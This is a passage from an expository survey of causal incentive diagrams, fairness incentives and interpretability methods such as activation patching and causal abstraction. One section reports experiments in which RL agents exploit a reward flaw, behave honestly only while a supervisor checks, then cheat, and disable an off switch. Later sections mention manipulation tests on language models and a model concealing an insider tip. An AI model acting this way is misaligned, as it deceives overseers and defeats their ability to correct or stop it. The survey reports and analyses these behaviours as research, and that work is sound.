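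The second fault is the gap in the proof mentioned earlier. Nielsen and Jensen infer that an agent needs an observation if the probabilities of its payoffs depend on what it observes, but they offer only examples for this half of their proof. Suppose a gamble pays 1 for certain if a coin lands heads, and 0 or 2 with equal probability if it lands tails. The probabilities depend on the coin, but the average payoff is 1 either way, so a gambler who cares only about the average gains nothing by seeing the coin before deciding whether to play.

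Even a small graph can be hard to analyse with general rules. The earlier signalling example has only a coin, a signal, a guess and a payoff, yet Carey and colleagues report that no existing criterion could determine whether seeing the signal might help the guesser. They settled the case by trying out a model, which anyone can do. These episodes therefore show that the general rules are not obvious, but they are not evidence that the rules reveal anything new about a real system.

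### Unfair predictions from fair labels

A result about fairness is a better test because it contradicts the common belief that unfair predictions come from unfair training data. In *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022) compare the gap between two groups in a system's predictions with the gap in the labels, the outcomes it learns to predict. If the gap in predictions is larger, the system has introduced unfairness.

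In one of their examples, a system predicts who will pass the final test of a music course. Half of the men and half of the women have high aptitude. Students with high aptitude pass 95% of the time and the others 5%, so men and women pass equally often. The system sees only an earlier test, which is biased. Men with high aptitude always pass it, women with high aptitude pass it 90% of the time, and other students pass it 5% of the time. The graph contains the path

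gender → early test ← aptitude → final result

and an arrow from the early test to the prediction.

If the system predicts each student's chance of passing as accurately as it can, it gives 0.905 to those who passed the early test and 0.095 to those who failed. The average prediction is then 0.52 for men and 0.48 for women, although the labels contain no gap between the two groups.

The remedy is to tell the system each student's gender. A failed early test is weaker evidence against a woman, so the prediction for women who failed rises to 0.136, while the prediction for men who failed falls to 0.05 (the paper prints 0.01). The average prediction is now 0.5 for both groups, but the prediction for women who passed the early test falls slightly, to 0.903.

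Ashurst and colleagues prove that a graph admits introduced unfairness if and only if some requisite input is d-connected to the sensitive attribute. This result allows any rule for scoring predictions. Some rules, such as squared error, make it optimal to predict the average outcome given the inputs. Under these rules, the incentive can exist only if two more conditions hold:

- The sensitive attribute is not one of the inputs.
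- It is still connected to the system's score once we know the inputs, so the system could gain by learning it.

Under such a rule, giving the system the attribute therefore removes this incentive whatever the rest of the graph looks like. A statistician could work out the music example without a diagram, but would have to start again for the next system. The theorem covers all such systems, and it implies that designers should give the system information about gender, which many would first try to hide.

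The scoring rule also affects how far a system's predictions differ between groups. In a hiring example, 80% of men and 20% of women have degrees in maths, and the rest have degrees in statistics. Mathematicians pass a hiring test 51% of the time and statisticians 49%, so the pass rates of men and women differ by only 1.2 percentage points. A system that must predict "pass" or "fail" does best by predicting "pass" for every mathematician and "fail" for every statistician, which widens the gap to 60 points. A system scored by squared error does best by predicting the probability of passing, 51% or 49%, which keeps the gap at 1.2 points.

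Another example shows how a diagram can mislead someone who reads it too quickly. Human reviewers score maths and statistics degrees equally, at 5, but add a point for men and subtract one for women. A modeller may decide that the route gender → degree → score is fair, because a degree is relevant to the job. But if 80% of mathematicians are men and 80% of statisticians are women, a system trained to imitate the reviewers from degrees alone scores maths at 5.6 and statistics at 4.4, so the reviewers' gender bias now affects scores through the route that looked fair.

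Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria can exclude incentives but not confirm them. To see how often an incentive that the criteria allow is actually present, they generated 1,000 random six-variable models that met the general condition and 1,000 that met the stricter one. The gap grew by more than 0.01 in 20% of the first group and 16% of the second. Random models may not resemble real data, so a designer can't infer from these percentages what to expect. Ashurst and colleagues also say that graphs meet the conditions easily, so a designer will seldom be able to rule out introduced unfairness.

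### Arguing about an arrow

Drawing a graph also lets critics dispute specific assumptions. The grade example has no arrow from gender to education. A critic who believes that teachers at the same school encourage boys and girls differently would add that arrow. The path gender → education → grade → accuracy would then make gender a requisite input, and the graph would admit a response incentive on gender as well as on race.

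The two sides now disagree about one arrow. Without it, men and women from the same school should get the same distribution of university grades, which the university can check in its records. A written claim that "the system has no reason to discriminate by gender" also assumes the arrow is absent, but a reader could easily miss that assumption.

Some diagrams add nothing to the assumptions used to draw them. In the recommender example with three variables, the path post → opinion → click shows an instrumental control incentive on opinion. But anyone who accepts the arrows already accepts that posts change opinions and that opinions affect clicks. Since the recommender is rewarded for clicks, we can conclude without the diagram that it may gain by changing opinions.

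The criterion for instrumental control requires only a directed path, so applying it largely restates the assumptions about which things affect which. Value of information is harder to see in a diagram, because a path may open or close depending on what else the agent observes. For the small recommender, the formal definition and the click rates, rather than the diagram, showed how far its success depended on the change in opinion. A diagram can be more useful for a large system, where people may overlook a path through dozens of variables.

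### Learning algorithms that respond differently

A correct graph describes what an optimal policy would do, but training may produce a different policy. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose chosen actions may be changed before they take effect, as when a supervisor overrides a robot. Langlois and Everitt ran four learning algorithms in the same environments and found three patterns of behaviour.

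In one environment, the agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and whether to complete it honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in simulation. If it would exploit the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3. The environment swaps the agent's choice of simulation or reality 10% of the time.

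The algorithms differ in how they learn from an overridden action:

- **Q-learning** records the value of each action that was carried out, and assumes that the best available action will follow it. When the supervisor turns "exploit" into "abort", the −3 counts against aborting, so exploiting still looks good.
- **Virtual Sarsa** assumes instead that the agent's own policy will choose the next action, and ignores the supervisor in the same way.
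- **Empirical Sarsa** uses the next action actually carried out. It learns that choosing reality leads to an abort, but not that its own attempt to exploit is the reason.
- **Evolution strategies** try many policies and favour those with the highest total reward, without tracking individual actions.

All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended with the behaviour shown in the table below. The average rewards follow from the payoffs, and the last row is for comparison.

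| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |
| Honest policy | Reality | Complete | Complete | 1.8 |

Only evolution strategies found the policy that maximises reward, which is to behave well during the check and cheat afterwards. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are preferable here despite their low rewards, because they cheat openly and so reveal the flaw.

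The same split appeared in two grid environments. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left an off switch alone, but drank whisky that made their later moves unreliable. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. None got both cases right, because each algorithm either took changes to its actions into account in both environments or ignored them in both.

An analyst who drew only the environment and the reward would correctly predict how evolution strategies behave but be wrong about the other algorithms. Langlois and Everitt instead draw the problem that each algorithm in effect solves. For Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, nobody modifies the actions in that diagram, and it admits no incentive to evade the supervisor. For empirical Sarsa, no complete diagram with a single decision exists, because the equations the algorithm tries to satisfy may have no solution.

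This saves the diagrams, but the analyst has to study the algorithm's equations before knowing which diagram to draw. The prediction therefore comes from the equations, and the diagram records it. The experiments also used small problems in which an algorithm could often learn a separate value for each action in each situation.

### Is reward what a trained system pursues?

Alex Turner raised a broader doubt in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations in a network led to reward, but this doesn't necessarily make the trained network aim at reward. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and would reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. An agent rewarded for eating pizza might end up wanting pizza rather than reward.

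In 2023 he added that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from the rewards it receives. The writer Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. For example, a program that plans by searching for high predicted rewards seems to aim at reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a later forum post about this exchange, calls for proofs or experiments that would show which algorithms aim at reward.

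Part of the dispute is about words. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a target state, which an agent acts to bring about, from a success metric, which determines how feedback changes the agent. Reward is a success metric during training. Once training stops, the agent still acts, but reward no longer changes it. An agent that keeps learning continues both to act and to be changed by reward.

The utility node in an incentive diagram can stand for the training reward or for the agent's own goal, and the conclusions differ. If it stands for the training reward, a response incentive means that every policy with the highest expected reward responds to the variable. This holds whatever goal the policy has, if any, so Turner's argument doesn't undermine it for a system that training has made optimal. But it may be a poor guide to behaviour in new situations, as with the CoinRun agent that ran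 past the coin. If the node stands for the agent's own goal, the conclusions extend to new situations, but the modeller needs evidence that the agent has that goal.

Training may also stop short of the optimum. If an agent never tries to tamper with its reward, training cannot reinforce tampering. A diagram can then correctly show that tampering would increase the agent's reward, although the trained agent never does it. A language model's behaviour before reinforcement learning is therefore important. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) isolates the effect of this initial behaviour by first training models towards or away from a target behaviour, and then rewarding that behaviour.

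### Incentives and language models

Most of the available evidence on language models concerns incentives they meet after training. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested frontier models on six tasks, varying the incentive to manipulate. In a bargaining task and a committee task, the incentive was part of the rules, and the models' behaviour changed with it (average absolute slopes of 0.250 and 0.181). In the other four tasks, the prompt only stated an incentive, and behaviour did not shift. The researchers had predicted this for one of the four, an inbox-sorting task.

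Su likewise found no detectable effect from describing incentives in a prompt. Both findings fit a diagram in which a promise adds no arrow to the model's payoffs, but they also fit the simpler explanation that the models didn't believe the promise or didn't care about it. The slopes show that built-in incentives matter, but an average that ignores direction can't show whether behaviour moved as the payoffs would predict.

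Evidence about rewards during training is more directly relevant to the diagrams. For example, a diagram of the rewards and penalties for the loan-summary model described earlier would have shown that favouring certain nationalities without mentioning them scores well, but not why the model learned to do so.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a paper on rewarding models for misbehaviour, includes prompts that could help distinguish the possible reasons why a model misbehaves. The opening message used in training comes from "John", who says he grades the model's answers and marks down caution. One variation paraphrases the message, another changes the name to Maria, and a third adds that John is off duty and isn't scoring the conversation. A model that misbehaves to earn a good grade should stop when John is off duty but continue after the paraphrase. A model that misbehaves out of a habit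 tied to the original wording should do the opposite.

Researchers could test a diagram by training copies of a language model on the same tasks, with one payoff changed for some of the copies. They would then check whether the copies' behaviour differed in the way the diagram predicted.

### Would another graph change the conclusion?

A reader of an incentive diagram can ask whether a different but plausible graph would have led to a different conclusion. If so, the conclusion depends on the arrows that differ between the two graphs, and those arrows need evidence. If every plausible graph leads to the same conclusion, it doesn't depend on any disputed arrow, though the diagram may still have helped someone find it.

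Adding an arrow into a chance or utility node never removes an incentive that the graph admits, because the node's function can ignore the extra input. To check a claim that a graph rules out an incentive, readers therefore only need to look for missing arrows of this kind, while for a claim that it admits one, they can look for arrows that may not be real. In the grade example, the critic's extra arrow overturns the conclusion about gender but can't overturn the one about race. In the recommender example, removing the arrow from opinion to clicks overturns the conclusion, and nobody can tell from the platform's logs which graph is right.

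Information links need separate attention because an additional observation can make an existing one worthless. The links can also be ambiguous. Langlois and Everitt draw an arrow from the rule for modifying actions to the agent's policy to show that training under a different rule may produce a different policy. Kenton and colleagues object that readers could think the arrow means the agent observes the modification when it acts. They redraw the diagram so that each decision depends only on the current state.

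The experimental results are the same under either diagram. But if a developer changed the supervisor's rule after training, someone who misread the first diagram would expect the agent to adjust immediately. The second diagram shows that the agent can't adjust unless the change affects the states it observes.

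## From incentive diagrams to the insides of neural networks

Incentive diagrams treat a trained policy as a single function from observations to decisions. Interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes that function. It could help answer questions that behaviour leaves open, such as whether a model answers honestly or only predicts what its evaluator believes.

A neural network is itself a structural causal model. It consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron's value, called its *activation*, is usually a simple function of a weighted sum of the previous layer's values. There is normally no noise once the input is fixed. A researcher can perform the intervention do(X = x) by overwriting an activation X with the value x and letting the later layers compute as usual.

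### Activation patching and mediation

*Activation patching* replaces an activation with the value it has on another input:

1. Run the network on a *source* input and record the activation of one component.
2. Run the network on a *base* input, but overwrite that component with the recorded value.
3. Let the later layers compute as usual, and compare the output with the ordinary output for the base input.

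Consider a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and an output y:

$$h_1 = 3x, \qquad h_2 = 2x, \qquad y = \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - 2).$$

| Base input | Patch | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | None | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | h₁ from x = 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | h₂ from x = 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | h₁ from x = 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | h₂ from x = 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

*Causal mediation analysis* uses such runs to work out how much of an input's effect passes through a given component. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define the indirect effect of changing the input from x to x′ through a component Z as

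$$Y_{x'} - Y_{x',\,Z_x}.$$

The second term is the output for x′ if Z had the value it takes under x. This is a nested counterfactual, and the test for an instrumental control incentive compares U and $U_{X_d}$ in the same way. In the example, changing x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 3. The indirect effect is 3 − 0 = 3 through h₁ and 3 − 1 = 2 through h₂. The separate effects don't add up to the total, as with the recommender's posts.

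The direction of the patch also matters. Inserting h₂ from the run on 0 into the run on 1 lowers the output by 2, but the reverse patch changes nothing. A researcher who tried only the reverse patch would wrongly conclude that h₂ is irrelevant.

If the input can affect the output only through Z, the indirect effect equals the total effect. The converse fails in this network, because the indirect effect through h₁ equals the total effect even though the input also affects the output through h₂. To rule out other routes, we also have to change the input while holding h₁ fixed. With h₁ held at 3, changing x from 1 to 0 lowers the output from 3 to 1, which reveals the route through h₂.

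*Path patching* changes a component's effect on only selected later components, much as a path-specific objective counts only effects along selected arrows. Some researchers also use "activation patching" for other interventions, such as deleting a component. Geiger and colleagues propose using the term only for swapping activations between inputs, which they call *interchange interventions*.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

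Patching can show that a component matters without showing what its activation represents. To address this, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, propose a simple algorithm whose variables have known meanings and match those variables to parts of the network. They then check whether intervening on a variable has the same effect as intervening on the matching part of the network.

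One example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The network might do this with an algorithm that first computes S = x + y and then adds z. Given (1, 2, 3), this algorithm returns 6. If we replace S with its value for (4, 5, 6), which is 9, the algorithm returns 9 + 3 = 12. If some location in the network stores S, we can run the network on (1, 2, 3), replace the activation at that location with the one from (4, 5, 6), and the output should also be 12.

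One test isn't enough, because other hypotheses may predict the same result. The table shows what we would see if the location stored various quantities and the later layers added whatever was missing:

| Stored at the location | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x | 9 | 9 |
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| y + z | 12 | 16 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 19 |

The first source can't distinguish between the three partial sums, but the second can. Geiger and colleagues require agreement for every pair of inputs.

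The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if intervening on the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms gives the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. In symbols,

$$\tau(\mathcal{L}_{I \leftarrow i}(x)) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}(\tau(x)),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm and τ is the translation. Exact agreement is rare in trained networks, so researchers report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of interchange interventions for which the two outputs agree.

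A real network may not divide its work into such neat steps. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) tested GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sums of three numbers from 1 to 10. From layer 5 to layer 11, algorithms that compute a partial sum were only partly accurate descriptions of the network, which suggests that it moves gradually from one stage of the calculation to the next.

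### Variables spread across neurons

A variable may also be spread over several neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example with two inputs, p and q, each 0 or 1. The network should output "true" only when both are 1. Its two neurons are approximately

$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q,$$

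and it outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. It is right for all four inputs.

Suppose we match p to h₁ and q to h₂. We run the network on (0, 1) and take h₁ from the run on (1, 1). The algorithm now has p = 1 and q = 1, so it returns "true". In the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94. They add up to 1.54, so the output is "false" and the match fails.

The neurons still contain p and q, but in coordinates tilted by 20 degrees. If we rotate the coordinates back, swap the first coordinate and undo the rotation, the network outputs "true" as well. *Distributed alignment search* looks for such a rotation automatically, by adjusting it until interventions on the network have the same effect as those on the algorithm.

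Geiger and colleagues found rotations with 100% interchange intervention accuracy in two trained networks. The first network was trained to detect whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, equal or unequal, and it stored whether each pair was equal. The second was trained to detect whether one sentence implied another. Further analysis showed that one location in it held the identities of two words. This location had seemed to store whether one word implied the other, as "dog" implies "mammal", because swapping both words also swaps the relation between them. The test therefore gave a perfect score although the network had not yet computed the relation there.

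### What doesn't carry over

Interpretability researchers have advantages that incentive analysts lack, but they also have to find the variables:

| | Incentive diagram | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | The modeller chooses meaningful ones | Activations have no given meaning |
| Functions | Mostly unknown | Known exactly |
| Interventions | Often costly or impossible | Researchers can set any activation |
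| Subject | What every optimal policy would do | What one trained network does |

Counterfactuals require fewer assumptions here because the functions are known. We can run a network with h₁ set to its value on one input and h₂ set to its value on another. The result is a fact about the network, even though that combination may never occur in ordinary use.

The graphical criteria are much less useful inside a neural network. In a fully connected network, each neuron can affect every neuron in the next layer, so almost everything has a directed path to the output. The weights determine whether an effect exists and how large it is.

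Utility, optimality and equilibrium have no direct counterpart inside the network either. A neuron doesn't choose its activation to maximise a payoff or find a new best response when a researcher patches its neighbour. These concepts apply to the training process that set the weights, or to the whole system's behaviour. Patching can show how a recommender uses its estimate of a user's opinion, but not whether every optimal recommender would do the same.

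Someone who has learned incentive analysis knows how to specify an intervention, isolate one causal path and look for others that could explain the same result. To work on interpretability, they would still have to learn how networks represent information. This argument is based only on the methods. Showing how well people do when they switch areas would require comparing the interpretability work of researchers with and without a background in incentive analysis.

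### When any algorithm fits any network

Rotations are only one way to translate activations into new coordinates. In their 2023 paper on theory, Geiger and colleagues allow any reversible translation, because they worry that restricting the method to simple ones could hide real structure. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that this freedom can make the test meaningless. They prove that any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network, if

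- the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text,
- every layer keeps enough information to identify the input,
- every layer has activations that would lead to each possible output,
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables, and
- the network solves the task.

The abstraction need only hold for values that some input could produce, and researchers usually test it on such values too. Roughly, the proof works because swapping a coordinate between two runs usually creates a combination that no ordinary input produces. We can then define the translation so that this combination corresponds to activations from which the later layers give the algorithm's answer, which means the translation performs the computation that we wanted to find in the network.

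Sutter and colleagues also trained such translations, which they call *alignment maps*. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm works out the order in which the names appear and then picks the right one. The researchers used small language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a flexible map, the algorithm matched even models with random weights, reaching an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. These models hadn't been trained, so the match can't have revealed a learned solution to the task.

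Flexible maps also erased differences between layers. In a small network trained to compare pairs of objects, rotations worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network kept its intermediate results. Flexible maps worked almost perfectly in every layer.

### Replies to the alignment-map result

One reply is that a good map should also work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their flexible map failed. They describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, meaning it fits particular cases without capturing a general pattern. But their learned maps worked on unseen sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary test set may not expose the problem.

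*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the theorem to an older philosophical debate about whether almost any physical system can count as performing any computation. It points out that Sutter and colleagues struggled to find suitable maps in their experiments, even though they knew such maps existed.

Another reply is to allow only rotations. In the sentence task, their accuracy rose roughly as the largest model learned the task, which we would expect from a method that detects real structure. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitive but say they can't justify it formally. There is also growing evidence that networks encode some information in ways that a rotation can't separate.

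*Parasite Features* (2026) reports that even linear maps can mislead, because some of them link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the proposed variable. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations failed on tasks that needed more flexibility, but more flexible linear maps made such false discoveries more likely.

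A high interchange intervention accuracy is therefore weak evidence by itself. It is stronger evidence if the map is simple, works on new kinds of input, and fails on a network with random weights. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that even exact agreement may not determine where a variable is located unless the definition also assigns each variable its own part of the network.

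### Does an internal belief drive behaviour?

Arghal and colleagues recovered the maze map using classifiers trained on a model's activity. Such a classifier can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. In their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues construct a network in which a classifier finds information that has no effect on the output.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) examined whether language models' written reasoning reflects how they reach their answers. It compared how well a set of interpretable features matched a model's activations with how much removing those features changed the output. When the match was better than the median, the effect was larger than the median only 54% of the time, possibly because other pathways carried the same information.

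Changing a model's behaviour through its activations doesn't necessarily reveal a goal either. Shkolnikov cites Mendozza and Søgaard, who found internal representations related to truth and changed the model's behaviour by altering its activations. He accepts that such experiments can provide evidence of a representation, but argues that making a model more or less truthful doesn't show that it favours a false answer in order to mislead someone.

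A researcher could investigate that by combining the two skills. In Shkolnikov's insider-trading scenario, Gemma preferred concealment more strongly when the manager didn't already know about the tip. In an incentive diagram, the manager's knowledge is the variable to change. The researcher could then take a component's activation from a run where the manager knows and insert it into a run where the manager doesn't. If the patch removed most of the difference between the two cases, the effect would depend mainly on that component. The researcher would still have to check that the patch hadn't just made the model more truthful about everything.

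Looking inside a network doesn't automatically solve the evaluation simulator problem described by Friedl and colleagues. Suppose a model's answer could depend either on whether the code is faulty or on whether the engineer believes it is. If the two agree on every available input, they also agree in every interchange intervention, so both hypotheses predict the same results.

Developers can already tell the two hypotheses apart by planting faults and looking only at the model's answers. Patching could also show where the model represents the fault. Developers could then inspect that location when the model judges code that nobody on the team can check. This would work only if the model represents unfamiliar faults the same way as planted ones. Developers couldn't assume that it does, as the map that failed on new names shows.

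## How hard the tools are to learn

Incentive analysis seems easier to learn than most of the mathematics used in alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Newcomers need only elementary probability and directed graphs. Most results concern variables with finitely many values, so the calculations use sums instead of integrals. They can check a graphical criterion by looking at the graph, and work out small examples by hand or with software.

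Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses may all be partly wrong, requires measure theory and convex analysis. Singular learning theory, which relates what a neural network learns to the geometry of its best parameter settings, requires algebraic geometry.

This comparison is fair for the first results a newcomer meets, but it doesn't show how hard it is to do useful work. Nobody seems to have studied how people learn incentive analysis or compared their progress with that of people in the other two fields, and people who entered this research don't seem to have published accounts of doing so. We can still divide the skill into four stages and look for evidence on each.

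| Stage | Test task |
|---|---|
| Read a criterion off a given graph | Decide whether a hay fever predictor needs to know the season |
| Draw a defensible graph for a new system | Draw a tutoring program and justify every missing arrow |
| Compute nested counterfactuals and equilibria | Predict what happens to fraud when the penalty doubles |
| Prove a completeness theorem or define a new concept | Repair the definition of deception, or find a criterion for remembering past decisions |

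### Reading a given graph

A program predicts whether a patient will have hay fever symptoms today. It sees the season and the local pollen count, but not the region where the patient lives. The graph is

season → pollen → symptoms

with two more arrows, region → pollen and region → symptoms, because regions also differ in air quality.

The season is still requisite when the program knows the pollen count, because pollen is a collider between season and region. A high count in winter is evidence about where the patient lives, and so about the air there. This is easy to miss, because the season affects symptoms only through pollen. The season stops being requisite only if the program also sees the region.

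Colliders have puzzled professionals too. Ellison (2021), in *Might temporal logic improve the specification of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs)?*, cites the finding that low-birth-weight babies are more likely to survive if their mothers smoked during pregnancy. Smoking lowers birth weight, but so do more dangerous conditions, and a small baby whose mother didn't smoke is more likely to have one of those.

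Teachers have found ways to introduce these ideas with little formalism. Lübke and Gehrke (2022) used causal diagrams in a lecture on random sampling and random assignment without formally discussing nodes and edges. In *Causal Inference in AI Education*, Forney and Mueller (2022) teach the rules of d-separation to high-school students and undergraduates through stories. In the story for colliders, two roommates each toss a coin, and a bell rings if the coins match. Forney and Mueller report that students were engaged and enjoyed the classes, but stress that their evidence is anecdotal and ask others to study the question properly.

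### Drawing a graph for a new system

Suppose a tutoring program observes how confident a pupil is, chooses an easy or a hard exercise, and receives a reward of 1 if the pupil goes on to another exercise. Someone learning the tools has to draw the graph for this example and say, for each missing arrow, what evidence would suggest that it belongs there.

Confidence affects the choice of exercise, and the exercise affects confidence, so a single node for confidence would create a loop. The learner needs two:

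confidence before → exercise → confidence after → pupil continues

Arrows also run from confidence before to confidence after, and from the exercise to whether the pupil continues. A learner might instead avoid the loop by keeping a single node for confidence and dropping the arrow from the exercise to it. The resulting graph admits no instrumental control incentive on confidence, even though the program may well gain by giving pupils easy exercises to keep them confident.

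Drawing the graph takes no advanced mathematics. It is hard because the learner needs to know how pupils behave, and because no theorem can show that the graph is wrong.

The best evidence on how beginners cope comes from medicine. Ellison studied 85 third-year medical students, who each chose a clinical guideline and some feature of a health service that might affect whether staff follow it. They then had to sort other variables into roles according to when they occurred, and draw a graph. Of the 66 students who completed a graph, 92.4% gave at least one variable the wrong role. Some roles caused far more trouble than others:

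| Role of the variable | Meaning | Misclassified in the graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Confounder | Affects both the supposed cause and the outcome | 3.1% |
| Mediator | Lies on a path from the cause to the outcome | 48.7% |
| Competing exposure | Affects the outcome but has no causal link with the cause | 62.3% |

Statistical models based on 50 of the 66 graphs would have given biased estimates of the total effect.

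Errors with mediators are the most worrying for incentive analysis, because an instrumental control incentive can exist only on a variable between the decision and the utility. The tutoring mistake is one of these errors, since it treats a mediator as a variable that only precedes the decision. Errors with competing exposures concern missing arrows, because drawing a competing exposure means claiming that nothing connects it with the cause.

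That last error rate may overstate the students' mistakes. Ellison's approach assumes that earlier variables affect later ones unless there is definitive evidence that they don't. If the marking followed this rule, it counted an arrow left out for a sensible reason as a mistake. The students were also beginners from another field, and their graphs had no decision or utility nodes, so we can't apply the percentages to AI researchers. But the study does suggest that sorting variables by time isn't enough, since Ellison found that it had limited impact. Ellison also notes that a graph reveals an analyst's imperfect understanding but does little to improve it.

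### Computing counterfactuals and equilibria

Suppose easy exercises leave every pupil confident, while hard ones leave only 40% confident. After an easy exercise, 90% of confident pupils and 50% of the others continue. If all pupils did easy exercises but had the confidence that hard ones would have given them, 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 66% would continue. The arithmetic is simple, but a learner can easily use the continuation rates for hard exercises by mistake, which would answer a different question.

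Equilibria go against intuition more often. Suppose a provider can secretly substitute a cheaper language model for the one its customer pays for, and the customer can pay for an audit. Each cell gives the provider's payoff and then the customer's:

| | Audit | No audit |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute | −6, −1 | 4, −5 |
| Stay honest | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, the customer audits 40% of the time and the provider substitutes 20% of the time. If the provider's loss from getting caught doubles from 6 to 12, the audit rate falls to 25%, but the provider still substitutes 20% of the time. Most people would probably expect less fraud, but the provider's rate has to keep the customer indifferent between auditing and not auditing, and the customer's payoffs haven't changed.

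The intuitive answer is right if the customer doesn't hear about the new penalty and keeps auditing 40% of the time. The provider then expects to lose 0.4 × 12 − 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 by substituting, so it stops. As in the job market example, a learner has to work out who knows about the change before calculating anything.

Researchers can make mistakes here too. In the insurance case study described earlier, most of the outcomes that went into the reported switching rates were not equilibria. There seems to be no study of how learners handle nested counterfactuals or equilibria in influence diagrams, and the research on teaching causal graphs doesn't cover them.

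### Proving theorems and defining concepts

Finite variables keep the objects simple, but the proofs can still be hard. Some completeness proofs are short, such as the one for instrumental control incentives. A complete criterion for when an agent needs to remember its own past decisions is much harder to find, and the criterion for soluble diagrams doesn't cover this case.

Developing new definitions depends more on finding good counterexamples than on technique. The three-part definition of deception wrongly covers the shopkeeper who sells sunscreen before a rainy day. A learner could add the condition that the sender must cause the false belief, which excludes the shopkeeper but still covers the woman who misleads a buyer about her car. However, this condition also excludes a seller who notices that a buyer has misread the contract and deliberately keeps quiet. Calculation can't settle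 whether the seller's silence is deception, because that depends on what the concept means.

### Language models on the same tasks

Language models can now do some of this work, which changes what a learner needs to be able to do alone. But the models' test scores need careful interpretation.

CLadder, a program released in 2023, generates yes-or-no questions at all three of Pearl's levels. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* that recent reasoning models answer over 90% correctly. But a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, reached 87% using superficial features such as the length of the question and the first two probabilities in it. Comparing those two probabilities is enough to answer many of the questions about the effect of an intervention. Deleting the description of the graph, the background or both lowered the accuracy of five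 frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have most likely learned CLadder's patterns from their training data, but their results don't fully settle this. The probabilities left in a question may reveal much of the deleted graph. Also, on deterministic counterfactual questions, the random forest did no better than chance (48.6%), while GPT-5.5 with reasoning got 94% right. The shortcuts the forest learned can't explain that score, although the models may have learned others.

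When asked for one-word answers, the same models did no better than chance on CounterBench, a set of 1,200 counterfactual questions with nonsense names. In the paper that introduced the test, *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a step-by-step procedure of abduction, action and prediction raised an older model's score to 89.9%. Part of the difficulty may come from ambiguous wording. A typical question says that X and V1 "together cause" V2, then asks what would happen without X. If V2 needs both causes, it won't occur, but if either is enough, it may. The graph is the same in both cases, so answering the question also requires knowing the function that relates V2 to its causes.

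A better test includes questions that have no answer. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) gave twelve AI agents stories, each with data from a hidden causal model. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, irrigation increases soil erosion, and an unmeasured property of the soil affects both irrigation and erosion. The subsidy doesn't reveal irrigation's average effect on erosion without further assumptions, though an analyst may think it does because the subsidy affects erosion only through irrigation.

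Every agent recovered the graphs from the stories almost perfectly. The agents differed much more in judging what they could conclude from the graphs, and their most common reasoning error was to claim that an effect could be worked out when it couldn't. On the harder of two exams, accuracy on yes-or-no and unanswerable questions ranged from 47% for Gemma 4 26B to 90% for GPT-6 Astra. Leban and colleagues also report that some models answered nearly every answerable question correctly but abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones.

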